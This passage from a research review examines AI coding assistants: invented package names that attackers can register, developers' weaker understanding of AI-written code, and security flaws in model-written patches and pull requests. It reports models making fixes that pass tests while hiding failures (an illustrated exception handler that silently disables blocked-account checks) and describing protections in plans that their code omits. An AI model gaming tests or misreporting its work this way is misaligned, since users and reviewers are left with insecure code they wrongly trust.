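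Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named didn't exist. Of 2,282 distinct invented names, all five models produced the same 104. (Earlier versions of the paper gave 127, a figure that others still quote, but some of those names turned out to be correct.)

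The 104 package names that all five models invented make up only 4.6% of the distinct invented names, but the models used them far more often than the rest. Churilov's counts for the five models add up to 6,363 mentions of invented packages, and the shared names account for 2,699 of them, or 42%. A programmer who comes across an invented name therefore has a good chance of seeing one that the other four models also invent.

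More than half of the 104 names are one character away from the name of a real package. Churilov suggests that the models learned some of the names from tutorials that call a package by an informal name, and formed others by applying a naming convention too widely. Either would explain why models from different companies make the same error.

*WildCode Revisited* (2025), by contrast, found that newer models mostly invented "one-off packages" rather than all inventing the same name. But it used only requests from real conversations that had led to vulnerable code. Churilov asked every model the same set of nearly 40,000 questions about many popular packages and topics, which is a better way to find names that several models share. Churilov didn't test agents that look up a package before using it, and neither result necessarily holds for them.

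People do install packages with such names. Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes an experiment from early 2024 in which Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under a name that models had repeatedly invented. It had 30,000 downloads in three months, though automated systems may account for some of them. Attackers seem to have made little use of the opportunity so far. Churilov found that someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 names within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had previously removed for containing malware.

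Of these results, the package names are the clearest case of models regenerating identical text. But a name is only a few characters long, so models could easily produce the same plausible name and still write very different functions.

### A claim about near-identical templates

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim about shared code. They write in the abstract of *AI Code in the Wild* that "near-identical insecure templates recur across unrelated projects", and suggest that shared models are responsible. They did not measure this, but such a measurement would be direct evidence that assistants spread the same flawed code through software.

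The body of the paper contains no such measurement. Wang and colleagues don't compare the text of flawed code across projects, count the templates or give an example of one. They report which types of weakness were most common in code they classified as AI-written. For one type, they classified 50.7% of the files as AI-written. These figures concern shared types of flaw and depend on how well the researchers could recognise AI-written code.

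Most of the code had no label, so the researchers used a detector that guesses from the code itself. They tested it on equal numbers of human and AI files. Its recall was 0.722, meaning that it caught 72.2% of the AI files. Its precision was 0.716, meaning that 71.6% of the files it flagged really were AI-written. These two numbers also give the share of human files that it wrongly flags. Take 100 AI files and 100 human files:

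- The detector flags about 72 of the AI files.
- Those 72 are 71.6% of everything it flags, so it flags about 101 files in total.
- The other 29 flagged files are human-written.

The detector would therefore report that about 29% of the files were AI-written in a collection that contained no AI code at all. Wang and colleagues applied it to changes in 1,000 popular GitHub projects from 2022 to mid-2025, and flagged between 25.4% and 45.4% of files, depending on the language. If *p* is the true share of AI files, and the detector makes the same errors as in the test, then

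share flagged = 0.722*p* + 0.286(1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives very different results from those in the paper:

| Language | Share flagged as AI-written | True share implied by the test |
|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | 45.4% | 39% |
| JavaScript | about 33% | about 10% |
| C | 27.3% | −3% |
| Java | 25.4% | −7% |

A negative share is impossible, so the detector must make errors at a different rate on real projects than it did in the test. That wouldn't be surprising, since the test used human code from 2008 to 2010 and AI code from a set of 165 prepared programming tasks. The error rate must also vary by file type, because the detector flagged only 9.65% of configuration and data files. The right-hand column is therefore no better an estimate of AI use than the paper's own figures. But it does show that false alarms alone could account for most of the code the researchers counted as AI-written,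 at least outside TypeScript and C#, the two languages with the highest rates.

The results on vulnerabilities have the same problem. Wang and colleagues attribute fewer than 25% of the vulnerabilities in their sample to AI, which is less than the 29% expected from false alarms alone if people had written all the code. The trend over time is even harder to believe. The paper puts AI's contribution at 60% to 68% throughout 2022 and at about 65% in 2025, but ChatGPT didn't exist for most of 2022, and coding agents were not yet in common use.

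The claim about templates could still be true, since models do repeat themselves and two people who ask for the same file server may well get similar code. Wang and colleagues say they will release their data, which would let others look for matching text. Until someone does, their paper is not evidence that near-identical AI-written flaws recur across projects.

### Flawed code as training data

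The example from 2010 also raises a longer-term worry. Models learn from public code that contains flaws, and people accept flawed code from the models and publish it. If developers train later models on that code, the flaws could become more common with each generation of models, even if nobody copied them by hand.

Some evidence supports the separate steps. The chatbot test suggests that models can learn a flaw from code that people wrote, although Akhoundali and colleagues couldn't tell whether the GitHub projects or the tutorials had more influence. Soltanian Fard Jahromi's group showed that changing a model's training examples changes how secure its code is. Liu's group found thousands of security warnings in AI-written commits to public projects, and the developers of later models could collect that code for training. But none of these studies followed flawed AI-written code into a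 later model's training data and measured the effect.

Newer models aren't getting worse on the available measures, which is evidence against a strong feedback effect. The lowest rate of invented packages in Churilov's test was 3.63%, almost the same as the 3.59% for the best model that Spracklen and colleagues had tested two years earlier. The one open model in Churilov's test had a rate of 4.8%, far below the earlier average of 21.7% for open models. Veracode's average for secure code rose from 55% to 62% during roughly the same period that large amounts of AI-written code were being added to GitHub. These trends don't rule out a feedback effect, because model developers also filter their data and improve their training methods, so flawed AI-written code could be slowing progress without reversing it.

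Churilov describes a more specific route, which Spracklen and other colleagues identified in later work. They had developed a way to train models not to invent package names, using the public registry to decide which names are real. If an attacker has already registered an invented name, the training would treat that name as real and reinforce the mistake. Churilov's count of registrations suggests that this could happen with about 1% of invented names within six months, but doesn't show that it has happened to any model.

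Corrections can also enter the training data. Mozilla's documentation has had a safe version of the file server since 2022, and Akhoundali and colleagues have added explanations of the flaw to the original gist and both Stack Overflow pages. Models trained after these changes may have learned from them, though projects that contain the flaw still greatly outnumber the corrected pages.

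## Whether developers understand the code they accept

Researchers test whether people understand the code they accept from a model by having them write programs with and without an assistant, then testing them on the result. In five such experiments since late 2025, people mostly understood code less well when a model had written it. The size of the loss depended heavily on how they used the model and what they were tested on.

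### Finding planted errors

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) asked 35 people, from undergraduates to professional developers, to write one short Java program themselves and another with an AI chatbot. The researchers then planted errors in both programs and had the participants look for them.

The researchers used a crossover design, in which every participant works in every condition. The three tasks were removing the last line break from a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating an invoice. Each participant solved one task alone and one with the chatbot, and for the third only read the description and was given a finished solution. The pairing of tasks with conditions and the order both varied between participants, so that an easy task or growing tiredness wouldn't favour one condition. Because everyone worked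 in all three conditions, a strong programmer would also raise the scores in all of them.

The participants did not know they would be tested on their code. Before the test, the researchers checked that each program worked. They then made four small changes to it (five in the supplied solution), such as adding one to a number or reversing a condition.

| | Own code | Written with the chatbot | Unfamiliar code |
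|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Adjusted time per error found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Share of found errors spotted from memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | not applicable |

People searched their own code 20% faster and found 11% more of the errors in it, a gap of 8.5 percentage points. Adjusted for differences in experience, task and order, search times were 22% lower for people's own code, which is only just statistically significant (p = 0.043, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time).

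The chatbot also cut the average programming time from almost 25 minutes to under 15, but people spent half a minute longer searching and missed about one extra error in every twelve. Many developers would accept that tradeoff for a single short function. Oertel and colleagues describe the drawback as small and quickly offset, and call for studies of larger systems.

Participants took longer to find each error when more of the chatbot's lines ended up in their program, or when they had pasted more of the task description into the chat. Doing both delayed them by more than the sum of the two effects. People who rated themselves as more experienced with language models also took longer. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so the results need to be replicated.

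Part of the gap may be due to memory more than understanding. People found most of the errors in their own code because they remembered the original line. They took the test in the same session, so that advantage would probably fade within weeks. Every planted error also changed a line that had been correct. The check missing from the invoice function was never there, so remembering the original code wouldn't help anyone notice that it was missing.

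The chatbot ran on Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model from 2025, with its reasoning mode switched off. When the researchers gave it only the description of the grades task, its first attempt failed all ten times. Participants often had to correct it, which may have taught them something about the code. With a stronger model, they might have less to correct and so understand less, but the code might also be closer to what they expect, which would make it easier to follow.

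### Learning an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly divided 52 developers into two groups and gave everyone two small tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of the developers had used Trio before. One group could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

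The group without the assistant scored 4.15 points higher out of 27. To compare results from different tests, researchers often use Cohen's *d*, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of scores:

*d* = (average without AI − average with AI) / standard deviation

The effect size here (Cohen's *d*) was 0.74, and researchers conventionally call 0.8 large. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person without the assistant scored higher than about 77% of the people who had it. The biggest gap was on questions about finding faults. People without the assistant ran into more errors during the tasks and had to solve them alone, which may have taught them how to do so.

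The paper describes the gap as 17%, but 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%. Anthropic, where the research took place, gives average scores of 50% and 67% in its summary, although its chart shows about 65% for the higher one. The result is unflattering to Anthropic, which sells coding assistants. People with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not significant.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the people who had the assistant by how they used it:

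| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
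| Repeatedly had it fix or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people who asked for explanations or concepts averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. So the assistant seems to have greatly reduced understanding in half the group and not at all in the other half. But people chose their own way of working, and those who asked questions may have been keener or more able. The groups are also very small, and the 86% comes from two people.

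The people who kept sending code back to the assistant to fix or check scored lowest and took the longest. This way of working is also the most likely to produce unexplained fixes.

### Coding agents compared with chatbots

Coding agents leave people with even less to do. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game like tic-tac-toe, with a five-by-five board and two moves per turn. Some used an agent that edited their files directly. The others used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1.

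Each student then answered 12 questions about the code they had submitted. A model generated questions specific to each student's code, and the researchers checked samples of the questions.

| Type of question | Agent | Chatbot | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Which of two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| What is this snippet for? | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
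| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

Students with the agent averaged about 67% across all four types, and students with the chatbot about 84%. The gap was largest in recognising their own code, which mainly tests memory. The gap in explaining what a snippet is for is better evidence of lost understanding.

The students with the agent predicted what a change would do just as well, and prediction is the skill a maintainer needs most. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that students who use an agent still understand how the website behaves even if they don't know the code. The sample was also too small to rule out a gap of up to about 17 percentage points. On this evidence, people are less able to say what an agent's code is for, but it is unclear whether they are also worse at predicting what a change to it would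 do.

Next, all the students had 20 minutes to add features to their own game using only the chatbot. The two groups did about equally well, so the finished games alone would not have shown the difference in understanding. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that agent users gained about 18 percentage points from starting with more complete code but lost about 20 because they understood it less well.

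The seven students who accepted the agent's changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions. The six who just sent the next request, which accepted the changes automatically, averaged 62%. These are small groups, and the students who accepted changes file by file also knew more about web programming beforehand. Even they scored lower on average than the students who used the chatbot. The agent's users also had more code to understand, about 125 lines of JavaScript compared with 83 for the chatbot's users.

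### Studies that found no clear difference

In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), Qiao, Shihab and colleagues had 15 graduate students add features to an existing web application of 3,818 lines, first without GitHub Copilot and then with it. The students passed an average of 4.2 of 13 tests without Copilot and 7.2 with it. Their average scores on questions about the application were 52% without Copilot and 48% with it, a small difference that could easily be due to chance (*r* = 0.14, p = 0.59).

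All the participants worked without Copilot first, so they already knew the application when Copilot became available. That familiarity should have raised their second scores, and it may have hidden a loss of understanding from using Copilot. The questions also covered the existing application rather than the code Copilot had just written, so the result doesn't contradict the other experiments.

In a study by Qiao and colleagues, the Copilot users who understood the application better went back to look at the code after editing it 10.8 times on average. The other Copilot users did so 2.3 times and spent about three times as large a share of their session reading Copilot's replies. The researchers can't tell whether checking the code improved students' understanding or whether students who already understood it were more likely to check.

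Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026) studied 21 people in *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*. According to Oertel and colleagues, participants showed no major difference in understanding with and without AI. But those who let the AI direct their work did well only while they had it, and struggled to explain their work or apply it to a new task. Shen and Tamkin found a similar split, in which the group average hides two very different ways of working. Studies of 15 or 21 people can also easily miss a moderate effect.

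*How does AI-assisted coding impact code comprehension?*, from the newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, reports a larger loss, with AI assistance cutting the odds of explaining code correctly nearly in half. If 70% of people could explain the code without AI, half the odds would mean that about 54% could with it, not 35%.

People seem to notice some of the understanding they lose. In Oertel's experiment, people spent about 20% less time per error for each extra point they gave their own understanding on a five-point scale. Balepur and colleagues also found that students' ratings matched their scores fairly well. Self-assessment is therefore more useful than Storey's warning about false confidence suggests, though 18 of 33 people in Oertel's study gave both of their programs the same rating.

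### Judging whether code is secure

People can understand what their code does without seeing that it is insecure. Two older experiments compared the security of code written with and without an assistant, and their results seem to conflict.

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) gave 47 people security-related tasks, including encrypting a message, querying a database and opening files only from a permitted folder. People with an assistant wrote significantly less secure code overall than those without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Those who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their requests wrote code with fewer vulnerabilities.

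Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2023), in *Lost at C*, had 58 students write a shopping-list program in C, some with an AI assistant and some without. If the assistant raised the rate of critical security bugs, it did so by no more than 10%, and the researchers concluded that it did little harm.

The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Perry's tasks could be solved with code that worked but was insecure, so participants needed to know the safe method or notice that the assistant hadn't used it. The main risk for Sandoval's students was mishandling memory, which C programmers often do without an assistant and which can crash a program in ordinary use. Sandoval's assistant also completed code as the students typed, while Perry's participants sent requests and received whole answers. Working line by line may have made the students pay closer attention to their code.

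Both results are dated, because the assistants ran on versions of Codex, an OpenAI model that is older than ChatGPT and different from the agent that now has the same name. Nobody seems to have rerun either experiment with a current assistant. In the repositories that Mao's group studied, AI-written and human-written code had almost the same rate of high-risk alerts. That fits Sandoval's result better than Perry's, but it covers only code that people had kept and labelled. Perry's finding about misplaced trust has had no similar recent check, because the newer experiments asked people whether they understood their code, not whether it was safe.

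### Cognitive debt in one person and in a team

Researchers use the term "cognitive debt" for both individuals and teams. For Oertel and colleagues, an individual's debt depends on the task. A developer may understand a payment system well enough to reword its error messages but not well enough to work out why it charged someone twice. Storey uses the term for a team's loss of shared understanding over time.

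A developer's failure to understand some code matters to a team only if nobody else can explain it. Suppose that each of five colleagues has a 60% chance of being able to explain a certain function, independently of the others. The chance that none of them can is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If assistants reduced each person's chance to 50%, it would rise to about 3%. But if only one person had ever read the function, the chance that nobody could explain it would rise from 40% to 50%. These numbers are invented, and in practice the chances aren't independent, because colleagues tend to find the same functions hard. Still, a loss of understanding like those in the experiments could matter much less to a team whose members read each other's code than to someone who works alone.

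Storey lists several signs that a team has lost too much understanding. Developers hesitate to change code they aren't sure about, newcomers take a long time to settle in, and people lose track of who knows what. She accepts that a team may take on cognitive debt deliberately. Her students were right to want quick feedback on their product, for example, even though working quickly caused them problems later.

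*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich et al., 2026) collects 76 sources published between February 2025 and September 2026, mostly articles by people who work in software. These writers describe developers who can't explain code they have merged and engineers who avoid parts of a system they no longer trust. One says that a fault that takes ten minutes to fix when somebody understands the system can take four hours when nobody does. Another worries that teams that don't understand their systems can't respond properly to security incidents. Others argue that the problem is human and that AI only amplifies it.

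Tavantzis and colleagues don't count how often each complaint appears, because people who write articles about AI may not be typical developers. The accounts also aren't fully independent. The number of sources peaked in March 2026, a month after a blog post by Storey popularised the term, and Storey co-authored both this review and Alakmeh's experiment. The researchers did leave out articles that only repeated her position. The review is good evidence that experienced developers recognise the problem, but not of how common it is.

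### Whether the gaps compound

The larger claim is that separate gaps in understanding make each other worse until much of the world's software is impossible to explain. Ginac (2026), in *Epistemological Debt*, describes how this might begin inside one organisation. Newcomers who have a model write their changes never learn how the system works, while experienced developers stop working through changes themselves, so their knowledge gradually goes out of date.

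Ginac gives the example of an engineer who designed how a payment service retries failed charges. Over six months, she approves a series of AI-written changes, all of which pass their tests. When customers start being charged twice, she goes straight to the check she built to prevent this and finds it working. One of the changes had moved the step that gives each payment its identifying key, so every retry now looks like a new payment. She is confident in her detailed knowledge of the system, but that knowledge is out of date. Newcomers would normally learn from people like her, and Ginac argues that this stops working when neither the newcomers nor the experienced engineers reason through the changes.

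A simple calculation shows what compounding would require. Let *U* be the number of unexplained functions in public software. Each month *a* new ones appear, and people explain, rewrite or delete a share *r* of the existing ones:

*U* next month = *U* + *a* − *rU*

With 1,000 new functions a month and 10% of the old ones resolved, the total levels off at 10,000. If assistants doubled the number of new ones, it would level off at 20,000. That would be a serious increase, but not a runaway one. For the gaps to compound, unexplained code must itself lead to more unexplained code, at some rate *c*:

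*U* next month = *U* + *a* + *cU* − *rU*

Growth speeds up only if *c* is larger than *r*. There are at least three ways that existing gaps could create new ones:

- Developers who can't follow a module let a model make the next change to it too. Tavantzis and colleagues found accounts of something like this and say that nobody has studied it systematically.
- A package's maintainers can't explain how it behaves, so the projects that depend on it add workarounds that they can't explain either. This is the step that would carry the problem from one project to another, and none of the experiments or accounts above tests it.
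- People lose skill through lack of practice and have to delegate more. Oertel and colleagues cite a survey of 299 students by Choudhuri and colleagues, in which those who used AI routinely and trusted it reported less reflection and critical thinking. A survey can't show which came first.

Nobody has measured *c* or *r*, either in one company or across public software. Ginac calls compounding within a workforce an open question and its spread to the wider ecosystem a conjecture. Researchers also disagree about what would reduce the total. Storey suggests that because generating code now takes little effort, a team could have an agent rebuild a feature with different tests or a new design, and recover its understanding of the code along the way. Ginac thinks regenerating code makes matters worse because it replaces the code without anyone doing the thinking.

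Ginac proposes comparing organisations with similar systems and staff turnover. Those that rely more on AI should take longer to diagnose unfamiliar failures but notice them just as quickly, and measured differences in understanding should account for the delay. No one has run this study, and even a positive result would apply only to separate organisations. To show compounding across an ecosystem, researchers would have to test the maintainers of connected projects repeatedly, probably over several years, and check whether understanding declined in one project before it declined in the projects that depend on it.

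### How much of this is new

The main objection is that programmers have never understood most of the code they run. Few developers read the packages their projects depend on, and people also pasted forum code they couldn't follow, as several of Acar's participants admitted. Storey concedes that cognitive debt isn't new but argues that it now builds up faster and is harder to notice. She gives no measurements of that speed, and nobody has a baseline from before assistants to compare it with.

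Oertel's results partly support the objection. People found errors about twice as fast in code they had produced with the chatbot as in unfamiliar code. Developers routinely take over unfamiliar code from colleagues who have left, and these results suggest they would understand it less well than code they had recently asked a model to write.

The comparison between assistant-written code and dependencies is weaker. A developer who uses a package needs to know what it is supposed to do, and can usually leave the rest to its maintainers. Code that an assistant writes into a project has no maintainers except the people who accepted it, so if they can't explain it, there may be nobody else to ask. The difference is smaller for packages whose maintainers have abandoned them or no longer understand them.

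Balepur's experiment comes closest to a direct comparison with forum code, because the researchers designed the chatbot so that using it would resemble adapting snippets from a site like Stack Overflow. Students who used it understood their code much better than those who used an agent. However, the chatbot's snippets were at most five lines long and took no account of the student's program. Many forum answers work as soon as someone pastes them in, which takes much less thought than adapting a snippet. A fairer test would compare people who paste a complete forum answer with people who accept a complete answer from a model.

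### Asking a model to explain the code

A newer form of the objection is that understanding code in advance matters less if a model can explain it on demand. Tools built for this can help. In *TARS*, Todisco, Della Porta and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant that explains code inside the editor and adjusts its explanations to the reader's role and experience. In an experiment with 18 people, those who used it finished tasks on Java code 26% faster and reported less mental effort.

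How often people ask for explanations varies a great deal. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the researchers could review how 25 people used the assistant, and 21 of them asked for at least one explanation. Requests for explanations outnumbered requests for code 79 to 51. These people were learning a new library and, according to Anthropic, knew that a quiz would follow. Balepur's students didn't expect questions about their code, and only about 7 of their 152 requests to the agent were for explanations. Working developers rarely face a quiz, so they may behave more like Balepur's students.

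Explanations didn't always help students. Six of Balepur's students asked the agent to explain the project. They averaged 64% on the questions, the lowest average for any type of request, although they had slightly more prior knowledge than the others. Six people are too few to show that asking did harm. The agent summarised its edits for everyone who used it, but they still understood less than the students with the chatbot. In Qiao's study, 10 of 15 students said that Copilot hadn't helped them understand the application, often because they had used it only to produce code.

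There is much less evidence on whether the explanations are correct. Neither Shen and Tamkin nor Balepur and colleagues scored the assistants' explanations for accuracy. In Kabanov's tests, models sometimes described the right protection in their plans and then wrote code without it, so someone who relied on the plan would wrongly believe the code included that protection.

A model can also give wrong advice because its sources are wrong. Ginac describes a March 2026 incident at Amazon. By the company's account, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says no AI-written code was involved. Better models may make fewer mistakes of this kind, but they will still depend on what people have written down.

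That dependence matters most for questions about why code is the way it is. A model can read a function and work out what it does, and the reader can check the answer by running the function. But the reason for a three-second timeout may not be in the code. If an assistant chose the number in a session that nobody saved, a later model can only suggest a plausible reason. One of the practitioners in Tavantzis's review considers an invented reason worse than an admission of ignorance, because the team may stop looking for the real one.

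## Fixes written by models

Developers often ask an assistant to fix code. A fix is especially easy to accept without understanding it, because the developer wants an error to go away and can see at once whether it has.

### How an assistant repairs a bug

A repair usually starts with an error message or a bug report. The developer pastes it into a chat with the failing code, or an agent reads it and searches the project for the cause. The model proposes a change and revises it until the project's tests pass, ideally including a new test that reproduces the bug.

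The work therefore counts as finished when the tests pass, and nobody has to find out why the error happened. But the tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. If the model also wrote the new test, the fix and the test may be based on the same misunderstanding.

### A fix that passes its tests

Suppose a website keeps a file of accounts it has blocked for fraud and reads it whenever someone logs in. A new installation doesn't have the file yet, so the first login crashes. A developer gives the error to an assistant, which returns this:

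```python
def blocked_accounts():
    try:
        return read_list("blocked.txt")
    except Exception:
        return []
```

The function now returns an empty list if reading the file fails for almost any reason. The login works, and the new test, which logs in without the file, passes.

Months later, someone changes the server's settings and the program loses permission to read the file. Before the fix, logins would have crashed and someone would have investigated. Now the function returns an empty list, and every blocked account can log in again without any error.

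The fix removed the crash, which was the only sign that the program couldn't read its list. It substituted an empty list, which is right only for a new installation, the case that was tested. It also created a weakness, because anything that makes the file unreadable now turns off the blocking.

A better version would return an empty list only when the file doesn't exist and let other errors stop the login. But someone could delete the file by accident, so it might be safer to create an empty file during installation and treat a missing one as an error. The right choice depends on what the file is for, which isn't in the error message.

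In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), Watanabe and colleagues examined how people revised agents' pull requests in real projects and found a similar pattern. They report that agents' code often handled errors too optimistically, without distinguishing recoverable failures from unrecoverable ones. Security repairs have the same problem. In *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that AI tools can stop a crash without fixing the bug behind it, and that benchmark scores often don't reflect the difference.

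### Patches for real bug reports

In *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?*, Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) checked whether AI-written fixes add security flaws. They used SWE-bench, a benchmark built from bug reports and feature requests, called "issues", in popular Python projects. Each issue comes with the change, or patch, that a developer wrote to resolve it, so the researchers could compare human and AI patches for the same issue.

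The researchers had Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, write patches for all roughly 21,000 issues. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model added in a later version of the study, wrote patches only for the 2,294 issues in the benchmark's test set. Both models received the text of the issue and the exact files the developer had changed. For the test set, the researchers also collected published patches from four coding agents. Nobody reviewed or corrected the AI patches before the researchers studied them.

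The researchers ran three static analysis tools on each changed file before and after the patch. They kept a file only if at least two tools gave new warnings about it. One researcher then judged each warning by hand, assuming that an attacker could control a function's input, so attackers may be unable to reach some of the confirmed flaws.

| Patches by | Issues in the set | Confirmed new flaws | Issues affected |
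|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 21,294 | 135 | 131 |
| Developers | 21,294 | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 | 2,294 (test set) | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 2,294 (test set) | 3 | 3 |
| Developers | 2,294 (test set) | 2 | 2 |
| OpenHands (agent) | 2,294 (test set) | 44 | 11 |
| SWE-agent (agent) | 2,294 (test set) | 4 | 4 |
| AutoCodeRover (agent) | 2,294 (test set) | 3 | 3 |
| HoneyComb (agent) | 2,294 (test set) | 2 | 2 |

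Llama 3.3 added 11 times as many confirmed flaws as the developers, though in fewer than 1% of its patches. GPT-5.4 nano and three of the four agents were close to the developers, but the numbers are too small to rank them. The fourth agent, OpenHands, added many more flaws, but 35 of its 44 came from three issues. Its patch for one of these issues was more than 500,000 lines long.

The elevenfold gap is less certain than it looks, because the filter may have removed many of the developers' mistakes. Before filtering, the tools gave almost as many new warnings for the developers' patches (1,398) as for Llama's (1,440). When the researchers checked 60 of the discarded warnings, six were real, four of them in developers' patches. If one in ten discarded warnings were real in both groups, Llama's patches would contain about 260 flaws and the developers' about 150. But a sample of 60 is too small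 to support that estimate, and the paper's counts for the individual tools don't add up to its totals.

The comparison also favours the developers because other people had already accepted their patches, while no one had screened the AI patches. The four agents resolved only 22% to 34% of the issues, so some of their flawed patches might have failed the tests and been discarded.

Some of the AI patches created new weaknesses. In Django, a framework for building websites, a bug put a sorting instruction in the wrong part of a database query. The developer's patch removed the instruction. OpenHands instead bypassed Django's query builder and assembled the query as text, which made SQL injection possible. In another case, the task was to strengthen the protection of stored passwords. Llama wrote a new component around a fast hashing function, although the project already had a slow one designed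 to hinder password guessing.

Flawed patches tended to touch more files. Llama's flawed patches changed 1.7 files on average, compared with 1.25 for all its patches, even though they contained fewer lines. The size and complexity of the project made no clear difference.

Sajadi and colleagues also link flaws to vague bug reports, but the evidence for this is weak. Only 40% of the bug reports behind Llama's flawed patches described what the program should have done. The researchers didn't label the reports behind its other patches, so 40% may be normal. Example code appeared in 47% of the reports behind the flawed patches and 59% of reports overall, but the researchers call this association weak.

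### Repeated rounds of repair

When a fix fails, people often send the code back and ask again. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (Shukla, Joshi and Syed, 2025) tested what happens when nobody checks the code between rounds. The researchers asked GPT-4o to improve ten short C and Java programs that had passed security checks, then to improve each result, for ten rounds. They did this with four kinds of request, which produced 400 versions.

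| Request | Vulnerabilities found | Of which critical |
|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 29 |
| Make it faster or use less memory | 124 | 37 |
| Make it better | 67 | 14 |
| Make it more secure | 38 | 7 |

The average version had 2.1 vulnerabilities in the first rounds and 6.2 in the last three. Shukla and colleagues report that critical vulnerabilities increased by 37.6% after five rounds. The original programs had no known vulnerabilities, so that percentage must compare the fifth round with an earlier round.

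In one program, the model removed a check on data size in the first round after a request for speed. In another, the model replaced safe database queries with queries pasted together from text after vague requests for improvement. Requests for better security improved the code in 27% of rounds, mostly the first three. Later rounds added subtler flaws, for example through unnecessary layers of encryption.

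The experiment didn't quite test repair, because the programs started with no known faults. Their security could only stay the same or get worse, and the model had no error message or failing test to guide it. The experiment is better evidence against asking for needless changes than against asking for a second attempt at a fix.

*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) describes a similar experiment, also on GPT-4o, with 96 chains of requests. Security got worse in 28.6% of cases even when the prompts explicitly asked the model to strengthen it. The researchers blame competing goals, which can lead a model to remove an input check while improving something else.

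GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better. A separate security review helped in Kabanov's tests of 2026 models. But people who repeatedly ask a model to fix or check their code may struggle to notice when a check disappears from it. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the participants who worked this way understood their code least.

### Security pull requests in real projects

Benchmark patches never reach a maintainer. To study changes that did, researchers have used AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by the coding agents Codex, Devin, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. In *AIDev*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026) describe a version with 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories, collected up to 1 August 2025. A subset of 33,596 pull requests, to 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, includes the comments, reviews and code changes. Most pull requests in the full dataset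 came from Codex, which OpenAI had released only in May 2025. Its share was about 90% in the first version, described in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025).

Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, searched the smaller part for security terms and found 1,047 matches. A language model then judged 675 of them to be about security. The most common terms among the matches were "injection", "crash" and "race" (a bug in which the result depends on which operation finishes first). These terms give only a rough idea of what the agents were trying to fix.

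*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at the agents' aims. It found 1,293 security-related pull requests in the same data, using a different search and a manual check. The agents most often did supporting work, such as adding tests, documentation or better error handling, rather than repairing a specific vulnerability. Maintainers merged these pull requests less often than the agents' other work and took longer to review them.

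Rabbi and colleagues scanned the code with Semgrep before and after each of their 675 pull requests. The tool reported 853 new issues in 104 of them (15.4%). The paper's percentages for each agent give these totals by outcome:

| Outcome | Pull requests | With at least one new issue |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 354 | 51 (14.4%) |
| Rejected | 219 | 29 (13.2%) |
| Still open | 102 | 24 (23.5%) |

The merged pull requests were about as likely to have a new issue as the rejected ones, so there is no sign that review filtered out pull requests with new issues. Maintainers gave no reason for 38.8% of the rejections, and another 12.3% were for inactivity. Only 10.5% were because the change would introduce bugs or break other code.

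The total of 853 issues is a poor guide to what reached users, because about half came from 15 rejected Copilot pull requests. Those 15 account for 289 of the 306 warnings about inefficient regular expressions, which are text-matching patterns that certain inputs can make very slow, and 92 of the 110 warnings about command injection. In merged pull requests, the most common warning was for path traversal, the flaw in the invoice function, with at least 57 cases.

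These are unverified scanner warnings, and the study didn't compare the pull requests with security fixes by people. It also didn't test whether each pull request fixed its intended problem. The 15.4% rate is far above the 1.7% for AI-written commits in Liu's study, but these pull requests averaged about four commits each and often touched sensitive code.

### Whether the descriptions match the code

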